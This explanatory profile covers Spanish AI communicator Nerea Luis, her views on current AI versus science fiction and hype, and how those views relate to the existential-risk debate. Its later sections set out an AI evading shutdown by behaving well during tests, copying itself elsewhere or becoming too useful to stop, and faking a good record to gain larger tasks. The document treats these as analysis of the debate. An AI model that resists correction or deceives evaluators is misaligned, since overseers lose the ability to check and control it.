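# Nerea Luis on what current AI can do, against hype and science-fiction fears

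## Who Nerea Luis is and where she has set out her views

Nerea Luis Mingueza is a Spanish computer scientist, consultant and science communicator who specialises in artificial intelligence (AI). She argues that public debate about AI should start from what present systems do, not from science fiction or marketing. She made most of her statements on the subject after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Her argument bears on a much larger dispute over whether more advanced AI could threaten humanity. Her published record is small, so it matters which words are hers, when she wrote or spoke them, and for whom.

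### Research, industry and consulting

In *The Generation that Finished Learning Analogically but Started Doing Business Digitally*, a magazine article about leadership, Luis (2020) gave her age as 29 and described several years in academia as a trainee researcher and teacher, followed by just over a year in industry. In the Portuguese edition, she adds that her education was public. She wrote that she holds a doctorate in artificial intelligence. *Nerea Luis*, her speaker biography for the 2025 EuroPython conference on the Python programming language, lists her doctorate as being in computer science. The two descriptions are compatible, since AI is a branch of computer science, but neither text names the university.

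Luis has done research in automated planning. Consorcio Madroño, a consortium of university libraries in Madrid, lists a January 2019 paper, *Plan merging by reuse for multi-agent planning*, which she wrote with Susana Fernández Arregui and Daniel Borrajo Millán. In automated planning, a program receives a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions, each with its conditions and effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Multi-agent planning does this for several robots or programs at once. If each one plans alone, their plans may clash when combined, and the merged plan then needs repair. Automated planning is an older branch of AI than the one behind ChatGPT. A planner uses rules that people have written, while a chatbot uses patterns it has learned from text.

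Her experience with systems that learn from data seems to come mainly from industry. UNO Magazine's *Nerea Luis*, a short biography from her early years at the Spanish technology company Sngular, describes her as a data engineer there. By May 2022 she was leading projects in machine learning, computer vision (software that interprets images) and responsible AI, according to *Master Class by Nerea Luis Mingueza* (Palacios Alonso, 2022), which announced her lecture at the graduation ceremonies of a computing school at Rey Juan Carlos University. By June 2023 she was Sngular's Artificial Intelligence Director. She has since left that post, and in 2025 EuroPython introduced her as an independent consultant and adviser and as co-founder of Lumi Labs.

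Her public work began before her career in industry. Palacios Alonso dates T3chFest, the technology outreach event she co-founded, to 2013. Google made her a Women Techmakers scholar in 2016, the Spanish Royal Household awarded her the Order of Civil Merit in 2019, and Forbes Spain named her one of its 21 "changemakers" in 2020. She was therefore already a public figure when ChatGPT's success brought new commentators to AI.

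### Her audiences, and who pays

She reaches her widest audience through television. She has presented technology for several seasons on *Órbita Laika*, a science programme on the state broadcaster RTVE, and has contributed to *Cuerpos Especiales*, a show on the radio station Europa FM. Viewers and listeners presumably want a short explanation of something they have heard about or already use. Young people may be harder to reach this way. Prieto-Arosa, Castellanos-Pineda and Túñez-López, in *Comunicación científica para jóvenes*, examined how *Órbita Laika* used TikTok and Instagram and found that the programme had only partly adapted to how those platforms work.

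Luis has also written for even younger readers. *Mi primer libro sobre inteligencia artificial* (Luis Mingueza, 2025) compares programming to writing a recipe and goes on to robots, the internet and machines that learn from people. Teachers want practical judgement about the classroom, which was the subject of her September 2026 interview with the education newspaper Magisterio. At EuroPython she gave programmers a talk called "The Boom of Generative AI: realities, promises and awkward situations", which suggests an audience that knew the tools and wanted to know where they fall short.

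4YFN's *Nerea Luis Mingueza*, a biography for a start-up event, lists consulting and advising alongside teaching and training at technical and business schools. Managers who hire an AI consultant have money at stake, and they want to know whether a system will do a given job, what it will cost and what could go wrong.

Luis explains AI to the public and also earns her living by advising on it. Consultants do better when clients think the technology is useful and its risks manageable, and her signed article of June 2023 appeared on the website of her employer at the time, Sngular, which sells AI-assisted software development. This commercial interest is a reason to check her claims about usefulness against outside evidence, but only a weak reason to discount her, because consultants also see projects fail, and clients who buy on inflated promises tend to come back angry.

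### The basic terms

The term "artificial intelligence" covers both Luis's planning research and ChatGPT, which causes a good deal of confusion. Most current systems rest on machine learning, in which engineers give a program examples instead of explicit rules. A quiz in Martín's *Mi primer libro sobre inteligencia artificial. Guía de lectura*, the reading guide to Luis's children's book, gives the standard example, in which people show the computer thousands of photographs of cats and it finds the patterns that let it recognise a cat by itself.

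Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code in response to a request. CATEDU (2026), in a training text for teachers, explains that such a model learns the characteristics of a large body of data and then generates new examples that resemble it. A large language model works with text. During training, it processes a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely, repeating the process over an enormous quantity of text. To write, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers turn the model into a chatbot by training it further to give helpful answers. An AI agent also uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little human direction.

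Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, though researchers disagree about how to test for it. Luis contrasts "General Artificial Intelligence" with "Specific AI", which works within a defined context, such as transcribing audio. A large language model fits neither category neatly, since it handles many kinds of task but doesn't do all of them as well as a person.

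Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. People who apply the term to AI usually have in mind systems at or beyond the level of AGI. Convincing fake videos and leaks of personal data are present harms of AI, and they can be serious without being existential risks. Hype means claims, often commercial ones, that a technology can do more than anyone has shown it to do.

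### What journalists asked before and after ChatGPT

Spanish journalists were interviewing AI specialists before November 2022, when anyone with an internet connection could start using a machine that writes. Until then, general readers knew of such machines mainly as a prediction. In May 2022 Carlos Santana Vega, who explains AI on the YouTube channel Dot CSV, told Jot Down Kids (2022) that we were moving towards a future in which machines would produce text indistinguishable from a person's.

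The first reaction was fascination with ChatGPT itself. In January 2023 the newspaper ABC (2023) interviewed the chatbot, asked it who it was, and took the headline from its claim that it had no hidden agenda or bad intentions. Opinion writers then published so much that González-Arias and López-García (2023), in *ChatGPT*, could study opinion pieces from the first 100 days in five newspapers, and Ortega Garrido, in *La prensa española frente a la inteligencia artificial*, could do a separate linguistic analysis of news and opinion in El País. The Spanish monograph *Inteligencia artificial* describes how press, radio and television were using the label "AI" as something almost magical, which few people understood though nearly everyone used it. It finds this understandable, because the systems had impressed computing specialists too.

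Experts now had to explain the technology and calm people down at the same time. Telos, the magazine of the Telefónica Foundation, put Luis on a panel with five others, including Ramón López de Mántaras, a pioneer of AI research in Spain, and Jordi Torres, a supercomputing specialist. *La creatividad de la IA permite comprender mejor cómo funciona la humana* continued the Telos series with another expert. Its questions cover the state of AI and its next advances, its ethical problems, and privacy and data security. The editors said they wanted to counter misinformation and myths.

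Luis's wish to set science fiction aside was common among Spanish specialists in 2023, which makes it less distinctive than a profile of her alone might suggest. Bifurcaciones' magazine issue *Inteligencia artificial* cannot predate March 2023, because its editorial credits GPT-4 with help. Its contents page has Richard Benjamins recommending some Dutch sobriety in the face of social alarm. The issue also includes an article by Juan Jesús Velasco whose title, in translation, begins "AI is not science fiction" and goes on to place AI in daily life and in companies. Luis's own article of June 2023 opens in a similar way.

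By 2024, questions about AI control and human extinction had reached general readers. In *Tenemos que pensar en cómo controlar la IA porque es muy potente*, Torres told Rada (2024) that people must think about how to control AI because it is very powerful and will change everything. An essay in Letras Libres (2024) that same month advised anyone worried about human extinction to worry about climate change, nuclear weapons or a meteorite instead of AI. Neither of these views is Luis's.

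The range of questions has since widened again. In November 2026, *Los riesgos de la IA y el futuro del empleo* (Hadad, 2026) reported the Spanish communicator Jon Hernández's warning that "we are creating a technology we do not understand", along with his views on regulation, jobs and the future of humanity. Three weeks later, in *Idoia Salazar, directora del Observatorio de la IA*, Baena (2026) interviewed Salazar, another member of the Telos panel, about chatbots that simulate affection. A handful of articles cannot establish how often journalists asked each question, but they give an idea of what an AI expert in Spain has had to be ready to discuss.

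### The dated record

Luis's article of 15 June 2023, *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (Luis Mingueza, 2023), deserves the most weight because she chose the topics herself (work, deepfakes and regulation), gave her reasons and signed it with her name and job title. She also mentions taking part in a meeting in Madrid with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, so she had heard at least one leading developer's case directly.

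The article's English reads like a translation. For example, it lists "a simple note" as a document, which makes little sense in English but is the literal rendering of *nota simple*, the extract that Spanish land registries issue. An argument based on a single English adjective in the article would therefore be weak. Luis wrote the article when GPT-4, the model that OpenAI had put into ChatGPT, was three months old, so it is good evidence of what she thought current AI could do in mid-2023 but poor evidence of what she thinks of the systems of late 2026.

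Interviews record her words, but journalists choose the questions and editors choose the headlines. In the title of her Telos interview, she calls the collection of training data "a first challenge". This shows that the issue concerns her, but not that it concerns her more than others. The interview's date is unclear because its text refers to issue 124 and its links to issue 123. The most recent item is Magisnet's *La IA personaliza el aprendizaje, pero no reemplaza el trato humano* (2026), from Magisterio's website. Its headline attributes to her the view that AI personalises learning but does not replace human contact. The remark is about education, and it would be a mistake to read it as a view about AGI.

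Talk titles and event notices are weaker evidence of her views. The title of her EuroPython talk includes both "realities" and "promises", but it doesn't show how she divided the two. An undated Hay Festival notice announced a conversation on technology and ethics between Luis, the electronic artist Mónica Rikic and the journalist Miquel Molina, but reported nothing she said. Radio and television appearances fall in between. A dated recording is excellent evidence of what she said, but a few seconds of banter with a presenter don't establish her considered position.

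| Date | Statement | Kind | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2020 | Luis, on leadership | Signed article | Her career and outlook before ChatGPT |
| 15 June 2023 | Luis Mingueza, on AI as a tool | Signed article | Her considered view at that date |
| Undated | Interview in the Telos series | Written interview | A concern about training data |
| January 2025 | Luis Mingueza, for children | Signed book | How she explains the basics |
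| 2025 | Talk at EuroPython | Talk title | The subject she chose |
| 14 September 2026 | Interview with Magisnet | Press interview | A recent view on education |
| Undated | Conversation at Hay Festival | Event notice | Her taking part, not her opinions |

Luis's 2023 article refers to "science fiction myths" without naming a film. Writers on AI risk often mention *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a military computer system tries to exterminate humanity, but no dated statement has been found in which Luis names it or any other film. The robots in Martín's guide to her children's book are real: Shakey, a research machine of the 1960s that planned its own movements, and the modern robots Spot and Atlas. Her own phrase, "science fiction", is therefore the safer description of what she asks readers to set aside.

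## What she says AI does now, against science fiction and hype

In the June 2023 article, Luis asks readers to leave behind, "for now", the science fiction myths about General Artificial Intelligence and to explore AI as a tool, "not only technological but also social and ethical". Her reason is that AI has "left the labs" and many sectors already use it. If so, people are living with the effects of these systems today, and debating imagined machines does little to help them.

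### The argument of the 2023 article

She begins with learning from data, and writes that models find some patterns people can't see. A model trained on chest X-rays, for instance, might pick up a faint change in texture that a radiologist overlooks. It might also pick up a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, and then make mistakes when another hospital uses it. Training doesn't separate the two kinds of pattern, because both help the model predict the answers in its data.

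Luis moves from patterns to bias. She writes that specialists learned from their mistakes to look beyond the technical side, and she calls diversity in data sets and in human teams "essential" for detecting and reducing bias. She cites no studies here and presents the point as a lesson from experience. More varied data helps when the existing data has too few examples of some group, as with a speech recogniser trained mostly on one accent, but it helps much less when the examples record unfair decisions. A company that trained a hiring program on its own past choices could add thousands more and still get a program that repeats its old preferences. Somebody has to notice that the choices were unfair, and a mixed team is probably more likely to do so.

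At work, she writes, AI is strongest in defined contexts and repetitive tasks, such as detecting anomalies, transcribing audio or pulling particular values out of a document. In most such tasks someone can check the result. A land registry extract, for example, names the owner of a flat and any mortgage on it, so it is easy to tell whether a program has copied the right name. A bank can run the program on a thousand extracts that its staff have already read, count the errors and decide whether that many are acceptable. Her contrasting example is reviewing the coherence of a text, which has no comparable set of correct answers and which she thought hard to automate fully. That example now looks dated, because people ask chatbots to do this every day. Her point about full automation may still hold, since an author may want a person to make the final judgment.

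Luis concludes that the future lies in "collaboration, not substitution", which is more than her premises support. She relies on a remark she heard from Altman in Madrid, that AI can do "tasks, but not jobs". But jobs consist of tasks. Suppose ten people in an office spend half their time transcribing recordings. If software takes over the transcribing, five of them could handle the remaining work, even though AI can't do all of any one person's job. Whether the other five stay depends on whether the office finds more work for them, which AI's abilities alone don't determine. Luis's other claim, that the impact will depend on the specific job, is much safer.

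She then discusses deepfakes, which are synthetic videos and voices that seem authentic. She worries that people will use them to spread misinformation and that trust will suffer. She says researchers are working on a kind of "digital signature" that nobody could remove and that would show how a file was made.

A program can attempt this in two main ways. It can attach a signed record to the file, so that anyone can check where the file came from and whether anyone has altered it since, but a screenshot won't include the record. Or it can hide a watermark in the content, as a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels or sound that a detector can recognise. A watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, though heavy editing may destroy it. A forger can avoid both by using software that adds no mark at all. The permanent signature that Luis describes was therefore still a goal, and she says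 that the work was in its research phase.

She compares regulating AI to making cars safer, which happened in steps, with seatbelts, airbags, sensors and the ITV, Spain's compulsory vehicle inspection. She imagines audits that would make AI systems more transparent and trace the data behind them. She sees early versions of these in licences written for AI models and in model cards, short documents in which developers state what a model is for and how well it works. The comparison conveys her general attitude that people go on using the technology while its protections improve. It is less useful as a guide to how to inspect AI, because an inspector knows what brakes should do, whereas a chatbot has thousands of uses and its developer can change it overnight. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, provides part of what she hoped for by requiring the makers of general-purpose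 models to publish a summary of the content they trained them on.

The article ends with a call for transparency and regulation to deal with AI's ethical and security problems, so that society can get the full benefit of AI.

### What "tool" includes and "for now" concedes

Luis calls AI a tool, a word that can make it sound minor, but she uses it broadly to include the data, the biases, the people affected and the rules. She also describes AI as a technology that "is deciding more and more aspects of our lives", which fits awkwardly with "tool" because we normally say that a person decides and the tool carries out the decision. When a bank rejects a loan because a program gave the applicant a low score, the bank has used a tool, but if no employee looked at the file, the applicant could fairly say that the program decided. Luis's broad sense of "tool" covers this case. It is harder to say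 how much independence a system can have before "tool" stops being a useful description, and the word fits AI agents less well than it fits transcription software.

"For now" is a concession, because there is no reason to drop a false story only for now. Luis was probably postponing a subject, either for the length of the article or until the technology changed. She doesn't argue in the article that AGI is impossible or far away, and she doesn't list the stories she counts as myths. Her claim is about what deserves attention first, so a reader could have agreed with her in June 2023 and still thought somebody should be working on the postponed subject.

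By the end of the article she uses "science fiction" differently, writing that AI has moved beyond being a science-fiction concept and become a reality in many areas of life. That is true, but it slightly weakens her opening request, because it means that at least one idea from science fiction has become real.

### What she expected in November 2023

Five months later, Sales put three questions to Luis and the rest of the Telos panel in *Desafíos y oportunidades de la IA*, for the magazine's issue 123. Asked first about the state of AI and its immediate future, Luis answered that AI was entering programs people already knew, such as office software, email, video calls and graphic design. She said people would quickly learn to get the most out of it in everyday tasks. The models would learn a user's tone and style from earlier documents, so prompts, the instructions a user types, would become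 simpler.

She was right about the software, though the prediction was fairly safe, since Microsoft and Google had both announced AI assistants for their office programs that spring. By April 2026, a slide presentation for educators, *IA y Educacion Una relacion con costuras* (2026), described assistants and agents as immediately available in text editors, email and teaching platforms. According to the slides, noticing when AI is present takes a conscious effort, and its constant availability makes it harder for teachers to make sound educational decisions. The tools arrived as Luis expected, but it is less clear that people quickly learned to use them well.

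Personalisation also arrived, though it works somewhat differently from what Luis described. She spoke of the models themselves learning from a person's documents. *Introducción al uso de ChatGPT*, a workshop handout, distinguishes what the model learned in training from what the service can supply when it answers: the current conversation, uploaded documents, web searches and, if the user has switched it on, a memory of earlier conversations. For this memory, the service stores notes about the user and gives them to the model with the new question, without changing the model's internal numbers. The result for the user is close to what Luis predicted, since there is less to explain each time. The existence of such workshops suggests that some people still need help with prompts.

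In her last, more specialised forecast, she expected Gaussian Splatting, a method for turning flat pictures into three-dimensional scenes, to become one of the next trends. The program starts with photographs of a place from several angles and represents the place as a cloud of soft coloured blobs, each with its own position, size and transparency. It adjusts the blobs until the scene, viewed from where each camera stood, matches the photograph. It can then show the place from angles that nobody photographed. The method did catch on among people who work with 3D graphics, but most people have probably never heard of it.

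Sales's second question was about ethics. Luis began with the data behind large models such as the GPT family, and the open problem of how companies should ask permission to use it and report where it came from. She mentioned Adobe's image generator Firefly as progress because, by her account, Adobe had trained it only on freely usable images. She then turned to who owns generated texts and images. She said someone may want to claim authorship of a good result, and someone else may need to establish who is responsible for a deepfake or a piece of disinformation. Both need a record of who made what, which is close to the traceability she had asked for in June.

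### The question to ask about an uploaded PDF

In her third answer, on privacy, Luis told Sales that many web services that make images, summarise meetings or answer questions about a PDF run on generative AI behind the scenes. She advised people to find out before using one whether it uses their data to retrain a model or only keeps the data online for a time in order to answer, so that they know what risk they are taking.

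Suppose a tenant uploads a rental contract and asks how much notice she must give before leaving. The contract contains her name, address and bank account number. The service usually extracts the text, finds the passages about notice, and sends them to the model with her question. The model uses them to write an answer and learns nothing permanent. The file may stay on the company's servers for an hour, a month or longer. An employee might read it or a thief might steal it, but that risk ends once the company has deleted every copy.

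If the company retrains on uploaded documents, it uses the text of the contract to adjust the internal numbers of a later model. Deleting the PDF afterwards doesn't undo the adjustment. A model rarely repeats a particular document word for word, but it can happen, especially with text that appears many times in the training data. So the tenant would be wise to black out her account number before uploading the contract, or to use another service.

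The tenant may have started with a feeling that "the AI will keep my data". Luis replaces this with a question about a company's conduct that the company's terms or settings should answer. Luis's advice needs a few additions. A service that runs on someone else's model involves at least two companies, and the tenant needs to know what each does with the file. "For a time" should come with a number of days. The tenant also cannot check the answer herself, so she has to trust the company or whoever inspects it, which gives Luis's audits a practical purpose.

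In September 2026, the Spanish television presenter Iñaki López asked an AI whether it had a plan to finish off the human race before 2030 (laSexta, *Iñaki López, ante su primera entrevista con una inteligencia artificial*, 2026). The AI's answer is worth very little, though this question, too, sounds answerable. A chatbot replies as its training has shaped it to, and it has no special knowledge of what other or later systems will do. The expert warnings that prompted the item could be right or wrong whatever the chatbot said, so people who want to assess them would do better to examine the experts' reasons.

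### Hype and the companies that buy it

Exaggerated ideas of what AI can do can frighten people away from useful tools or lead managers who believe the hype to pay for useless ones. Luis addressed the hype in *The Boom of Generative AI* (2025), a 45-minute EuroPython keynote in July 2025, listed at beginner level. In her abstract, she asks what is "truly applicable and transformative" when generative AI dominates the headlines. She sets out to "demystify the hype" and to look at how companies are adopting these technologies, "or considering adopting" them.

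The words in her parenthesis matter because a company that is considering AI can appear in a press release beside one that uses it every day. Claims about real use can also mislead. Suppose a supplier accurately says that its assistant takes ten minutes to write a report that used to take an hour. If an employee then needs thirty-five minutes to check and correct the draft, the job takes forty-five minutes, and a manager who bought the assistant expecting to save five-sixths of the time saves only a quarter. Luis planned to cover "comfortable and uncomfortable situations", which suggests that she meant to discuss cases where adoption goes less smoothly, though the abstract names none.

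Luis wanted her talk to programmers to raise awareness of "the transformation that is coming" and to relieve some of the "technological anxiety that sometimes overwhelms us". These aims are compatible, since someone can think that generative AI will change programming a great deal and that most sales pitches for it are inflated. But the coming transformation is also a forecast, and the abstract gives no date or size for it, so it deserves the same questions as the sales pitches. By saying "us", Luis counts herself among the anxious, or at least speaks as one of them, and she treats the anxiety as something reasonable people have.

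### From offices to classrooms

According to Magisnet's September 2026 summary of her position, Luis wants to use the benefits of AI while keeping a critical eye on it. She has said that AI personalises learning but does not replace human contact.

There is evidence for the first half of her statement, with conditions. CATEDU cites the educational researcher Benjamin Bloom, who found that pupils with one-to-one tutoring scored on average two standard deviations above a conventional class. That would put a typical tutored pupil ahead of about 98% of the class. Later studies of tutoring have mostly found smaller gains, and schools can't afford a tutor for every child. For generative AI, CATEDU reports a combined effect of 0.68 standard deviations from recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical pupil using AI would do better than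 about 75% of those without it. The effect varies with the circumstances, and it covers generative AI in general, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from personalisation.

The second half is harder to test this way. Bloom's pupils got personal attention and human company from the same tutor, so we can't tell from his result how much each contributed. Test scores also don't measure some of what a teacher does, such as noticing that a child has stopped talking to her friends.

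Luis's view of AI as something that works alongside people hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, and she kept pairing its benefits with cautions. She had expected personalisation in office software, and later discussed it in the classroom. She argued against science fiction in 2023 and against hype and anxiety in 2025. That shift may have more to do with her audience than with any change of mind, since she was addressing general readers on a company website in 2023 and programmers in 2025.

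In 2023 Luis defended collaboration partly by pointing to something machines did poorly, an argument that weakens as machines improve. Her 2026 remark is about what pupils get from people. Better chatbots don't refute it so easily, because a pupil might need a teacher's attention even if software explained fractions perfectly. But the remark is narrower, since it covers only education and not jobs such as transcribing recordings.

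### Whether a consultant is bound to reassure

A sceptic could say that this is to be expected from someone who sells advice on AI, especially as she has said she wants to ease anxiety.

Luis Mingueza's comments on harm are evidence against the simplest version of this suspicion, that she only wants to sell AI, because she could have left them out. Two of the three topics she covered on the website of a company that sold AI services were deepfakes and regulation, and she asked for audits that could raise such companies' costs. In Telos, she pointed out that developers had not settled how to ask permission for their training data, and she told users to be wary of services that much of the public was enthusiastically trying.

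El Plural's *El miedo a la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported a survey by Luzia, a company that makes an AI assistant, in which eight in ten women aged 16 to 25 feared that someone could use their image to create sexual content. Privacy was another main worry. In 2023, Luis had presented deepfakes as a problem of misinformation. The survey doesn't measure how often people make these sexual images, but it does show that deepfakes are more than a misinformation problem. A fabricated sexual image can hurt the woman in it even if every viewer knows it is false, so a signature that identifies it as synthetic would solve only part of the problem.

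It is harder to dismiss the suspicion that Luis favours harms a consultant can help with. Nearly every harm she names in these statements comes with a remedy: diverse teams for bias, signatures for deepfakes, audits for opaque models, and better licences for private data. But an engineer would naturally pick out these problems too, so her training and her commercial interest would lead her to much the same list. Her statements about harm show that she doesn't simply reassure people, but not whether she would give as much attention to a danger that nobody yet knew how to remedy.

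## How her view relates to the argument that AI could threaten humanity

There is no known dated statement by Luis about human extinction or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. There is also no known comment by her on the March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, or on the calls for a slowdown that company heads made in September 2026. Her closest remark came in June 2023, when she asked readers to leave the myths about General Artificial Intelligence aside "for now". Her views on current AI are relevant to the existential-risk argument, but any conclusion drawn from them about that argument is analysis, not her opinion.

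Luis's silence on the argument that AI could threaten humanity is weak evidence of what she thinks about it. In *Cómo regular el auge de la IA*, Terrasa (2023) collected experts' reactions to the letter for the newspaper El Mundo but did not quote Luis. In *Expertos españoles abordan los retos éticos, de seguridad y regulación*, Sales asked the Telos panel about the state of AI, its ethical challenges and privacy, but not about extinction. Two other panellists brought up human-level AI, so Luis could have raised the subject too. But she had only a few short paragraphs, and what she chose to include is a poor guide to how she would answer a direct question. Magisnet published her latest interview on 14 September 2026, in the middle of the slowdown debate, under a headline about education.

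### An argument without robots

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down, a day after OpenAI had done the same. laSexta's *La inteligencia artificial sigue preocupando* (2026) quotes his warning that, without control, AI "could exceed our capacity to understand and control these systems". *El director ejecutivo de Anthropic pide la desaceleración inmediata del desarrollo* (Mosos Franco, 2026) reports that he wanted the models' capabilities to improve more slowly, which is different from wanting people to use them less.

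Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a longer and darker version of Amodei's warning. He wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and discussed the danger with Greenberg in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Amodei and Soares want different policies, but their warnings follow much the same four steps.

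The argument that AI could threaten humanity starts from the premise that AI may eventually surpass people in research, planning, programming and persuasion, the abilities that give humans their power over everything else on the planet. It concerns future systems, and it is uncertain when they might arrive.

The next step in the argument is about goals. In Soares's account, developers grow an AI rather than craft it. They adjust its internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, instead of writing its goals line by line, and many different internal patterns can produce the same good scores. The usual analogy is with human evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sweetness that led them to ripe fruit but now leads people to drink sweeteners with no calories. A model might likewise acquire an aim that matches the intended one only in the situations its developers tested. The X-ray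 program that learns a scanner's mark instead of the disease is a small example, so the bias that Luis worries about has the same cause as this problem with goals.

People can also give an AI the wrong goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California whose name headed the pause letter, compares AI to the genie in the lamp. In his version, which Terrasa repeats, the genie does what you ask, and the third wish is always to undo the first two.

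People normally deal with a faulty machine by switching it off and repairing it. Proponents of the argument say a capable AI system would have a reason to prevent this whatever its goal was, because it couldn't achieve the goal once it was switched off. It might behave well during tests, copy itself elsewhere or become too useful to stop. If such a failure were permanent, nobody could learn from it and try again, so they conclude that prevention has to start before dangerous systems exist.

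Each of the first three steps is uncertain, so their probabilities must be multiplied. Someone who gives even odds that superhuman AI will arrive, that it will then have the wrong goals, and that it will then escape correction gets a combined chance of one in eight, or one in a thousand if they put each step at one in ten. Yudkowsky, whom Terrasa also quotes, expects everyone on Earth to die if anybody builds too powerful an AI under present conditions, while Amodei continues to build AI and asks for more time.

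None of the steps in the argument requires a robot, because a system with an internet connection can write code, send messages, move money and persuade people to do things for it. The system doesn't need to hate people either, just as a farmer who ploughs a field destroys the nests in it without having anything against birds. It can also have a "goal" without being conscious. A chess program pursues checkmate in the sense that it keeps choosing moves that lead there, whatever its opponent does, and nobody thinks it feels anything. Parolari (2026), in *Una IA superinteligente no tendría que atacarnos para dejarnos fuera de juego*, described a version without an attack, in which people keep getting apparently perfect answers but can no longer check how the machine reached them or what aims it is pursuing.

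Rejecting the film scenario therefore does not weaken the argument that AI could threaten humanity. When Rada asked Jordi Torres in 2024 whether AI might one day regulate itself, Torres objected that the question assumed a self-aware machine, which he called science fiction and beyond current technology. He may well be right about self-awareness, but a system could resist correction without being self-aware.

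### Is present AI too weak to matter?

Luis's advice to start from what AI does now could mean that present systems are too weak to threaten humanity. It could also mean that present harms deserve attention first, or simply that people understand AI better when an explanation begins with something they know.

The claim about weakness was reasonable in June 2023. But the pause letter concerned systems more powerful than GPT-4, so someone could have thought GPT-4 no threat to humanity and still signed. A description of today's AI counts against the argument only if progress is about to stall or is not leading towards the kind of AI the argument concerns. In Telos, Ramón López de Mántaras came close to claiming this. He saw no progress towards a general AI that really understands the world, and he denied that generative AI was a step towards one. He pointed to the people in poorer countries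 who label images and clean up models' output for about half a euro an hour, and took the growing need for their work as a sign that general AI was not close.

Torres was less sure. He told Sales that AI had "skills without comprehension", and that developers could not keep multiplying data and computing power for much longer. He said human-like intelligence would need breakthroughs that might never come, but that the pace of progress could surprise us again.

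METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon". It gives the model tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. The time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) put the best model's horizon at about an hour and the doubling time at about seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (20 November 2026) reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

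At the newer rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. A school textbook that was accurate in September would understate it more than fivefold by June. Luis's method of starting from what systems do now still works at this pace, but any description of current systems needs a date and frequent updates.

Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, which is also a reason to question the word "tool". Suppose the owner of a small hotel asks an AI agent to move ten years of bookings to a new system. The agent decides which duplicate guests to merge, which old records to drop and what to do about a payment that doesn't add up. The owner sees only her request and a working booking page. "Tool" still fits her responsibility, because she set the agent going and should answer to a guest whose reservation has vanished, but it is becoming a less accurate description of how much she controls.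 Idoia Salazar was right to worry in Telos that AI can act autonomously and that people tend to trust it too much.

METR's tasks have changed since March 2025, so the jump from one hour to 27 is only a rough comparison. A model that fails half the time needs supervision, and much of a hotel manager's work has no answer that a program can check. The figures also don't measure a system's goals. They make it much harder to argue that AI is too weak to threaten humanity, but they support only part of what the case for a threat claims about AI's ability.

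### What deserves attention first

Luis's words better fit a claim about priorities. AI already harms people, and helping them doesn't require agreement on what it will do in the future. ELLIS Alicante's *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) made this case against the letter, calling for intelligent regulation and an end to abusive practices, and warning against "sensationalistic apocalypticism". The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh told Terrasa much the same: "We don't need science fiction." His worry about losing control was that AI might stay in the hands of the big technology companies.

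Many people who argue this way fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested that fear in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some read about its immediate effects on society, and others read about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones.

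That is good evidence against the simple version of the fear. But although a person can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, an inspector has to divide limited hours between them. The experiments measured reactions to headlines, so they don't show what months of coverage would do or how a government would divide its budget.

Luis's comparison between AI and cars reveals a deeper disagreement. Car safety can improve gradually, with additions such as seatbelts, because a crash leaves most people alive to improve the next car. Someone who accepts the argument's step about correction fears an AI accident after which nobody can make the next system safer.

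Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer probably the best defence of the gradual approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which were important but stayed under human control. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting them. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change their habits and rules. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Slow adoption gives people time to find faults. A company is also unlikely to hand important work to a system that has misread simpler instructions, so serious misunderstandings should show up before they can do much harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient than restrict who may build powerful AI, partly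 because restrictions concentrate power.

One good reply is that a system might do small jobs well in order to be given large ones, which would make its record falsely reassuring. Another is that a developer using AI in its own laboratory to build better AI doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganise. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, from November 2025, records a discussion between Narayanan and Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* has superhuman AI arriving within a few years. The two sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it came soon. They still disagreed about how soon to expect it. METR's figures of November 2026 somewhat support the forecasters' view, although completing a long software task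 is still far from running a company.

Luis's view conflicts with this argument less in practice than in theory. Audits and transparency, which she asked for in 2023, would help against biased hiring programs and also give outsiders a better view of dangerous capabilities. But work on deepfakes won't also produce a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Putting present harms first is a sensible rule for one consultant or one data protection agency, but a poor one for everybody to follow at once, because the harder research would then start only when somebody already needed the results.

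### How to explain AI to the public

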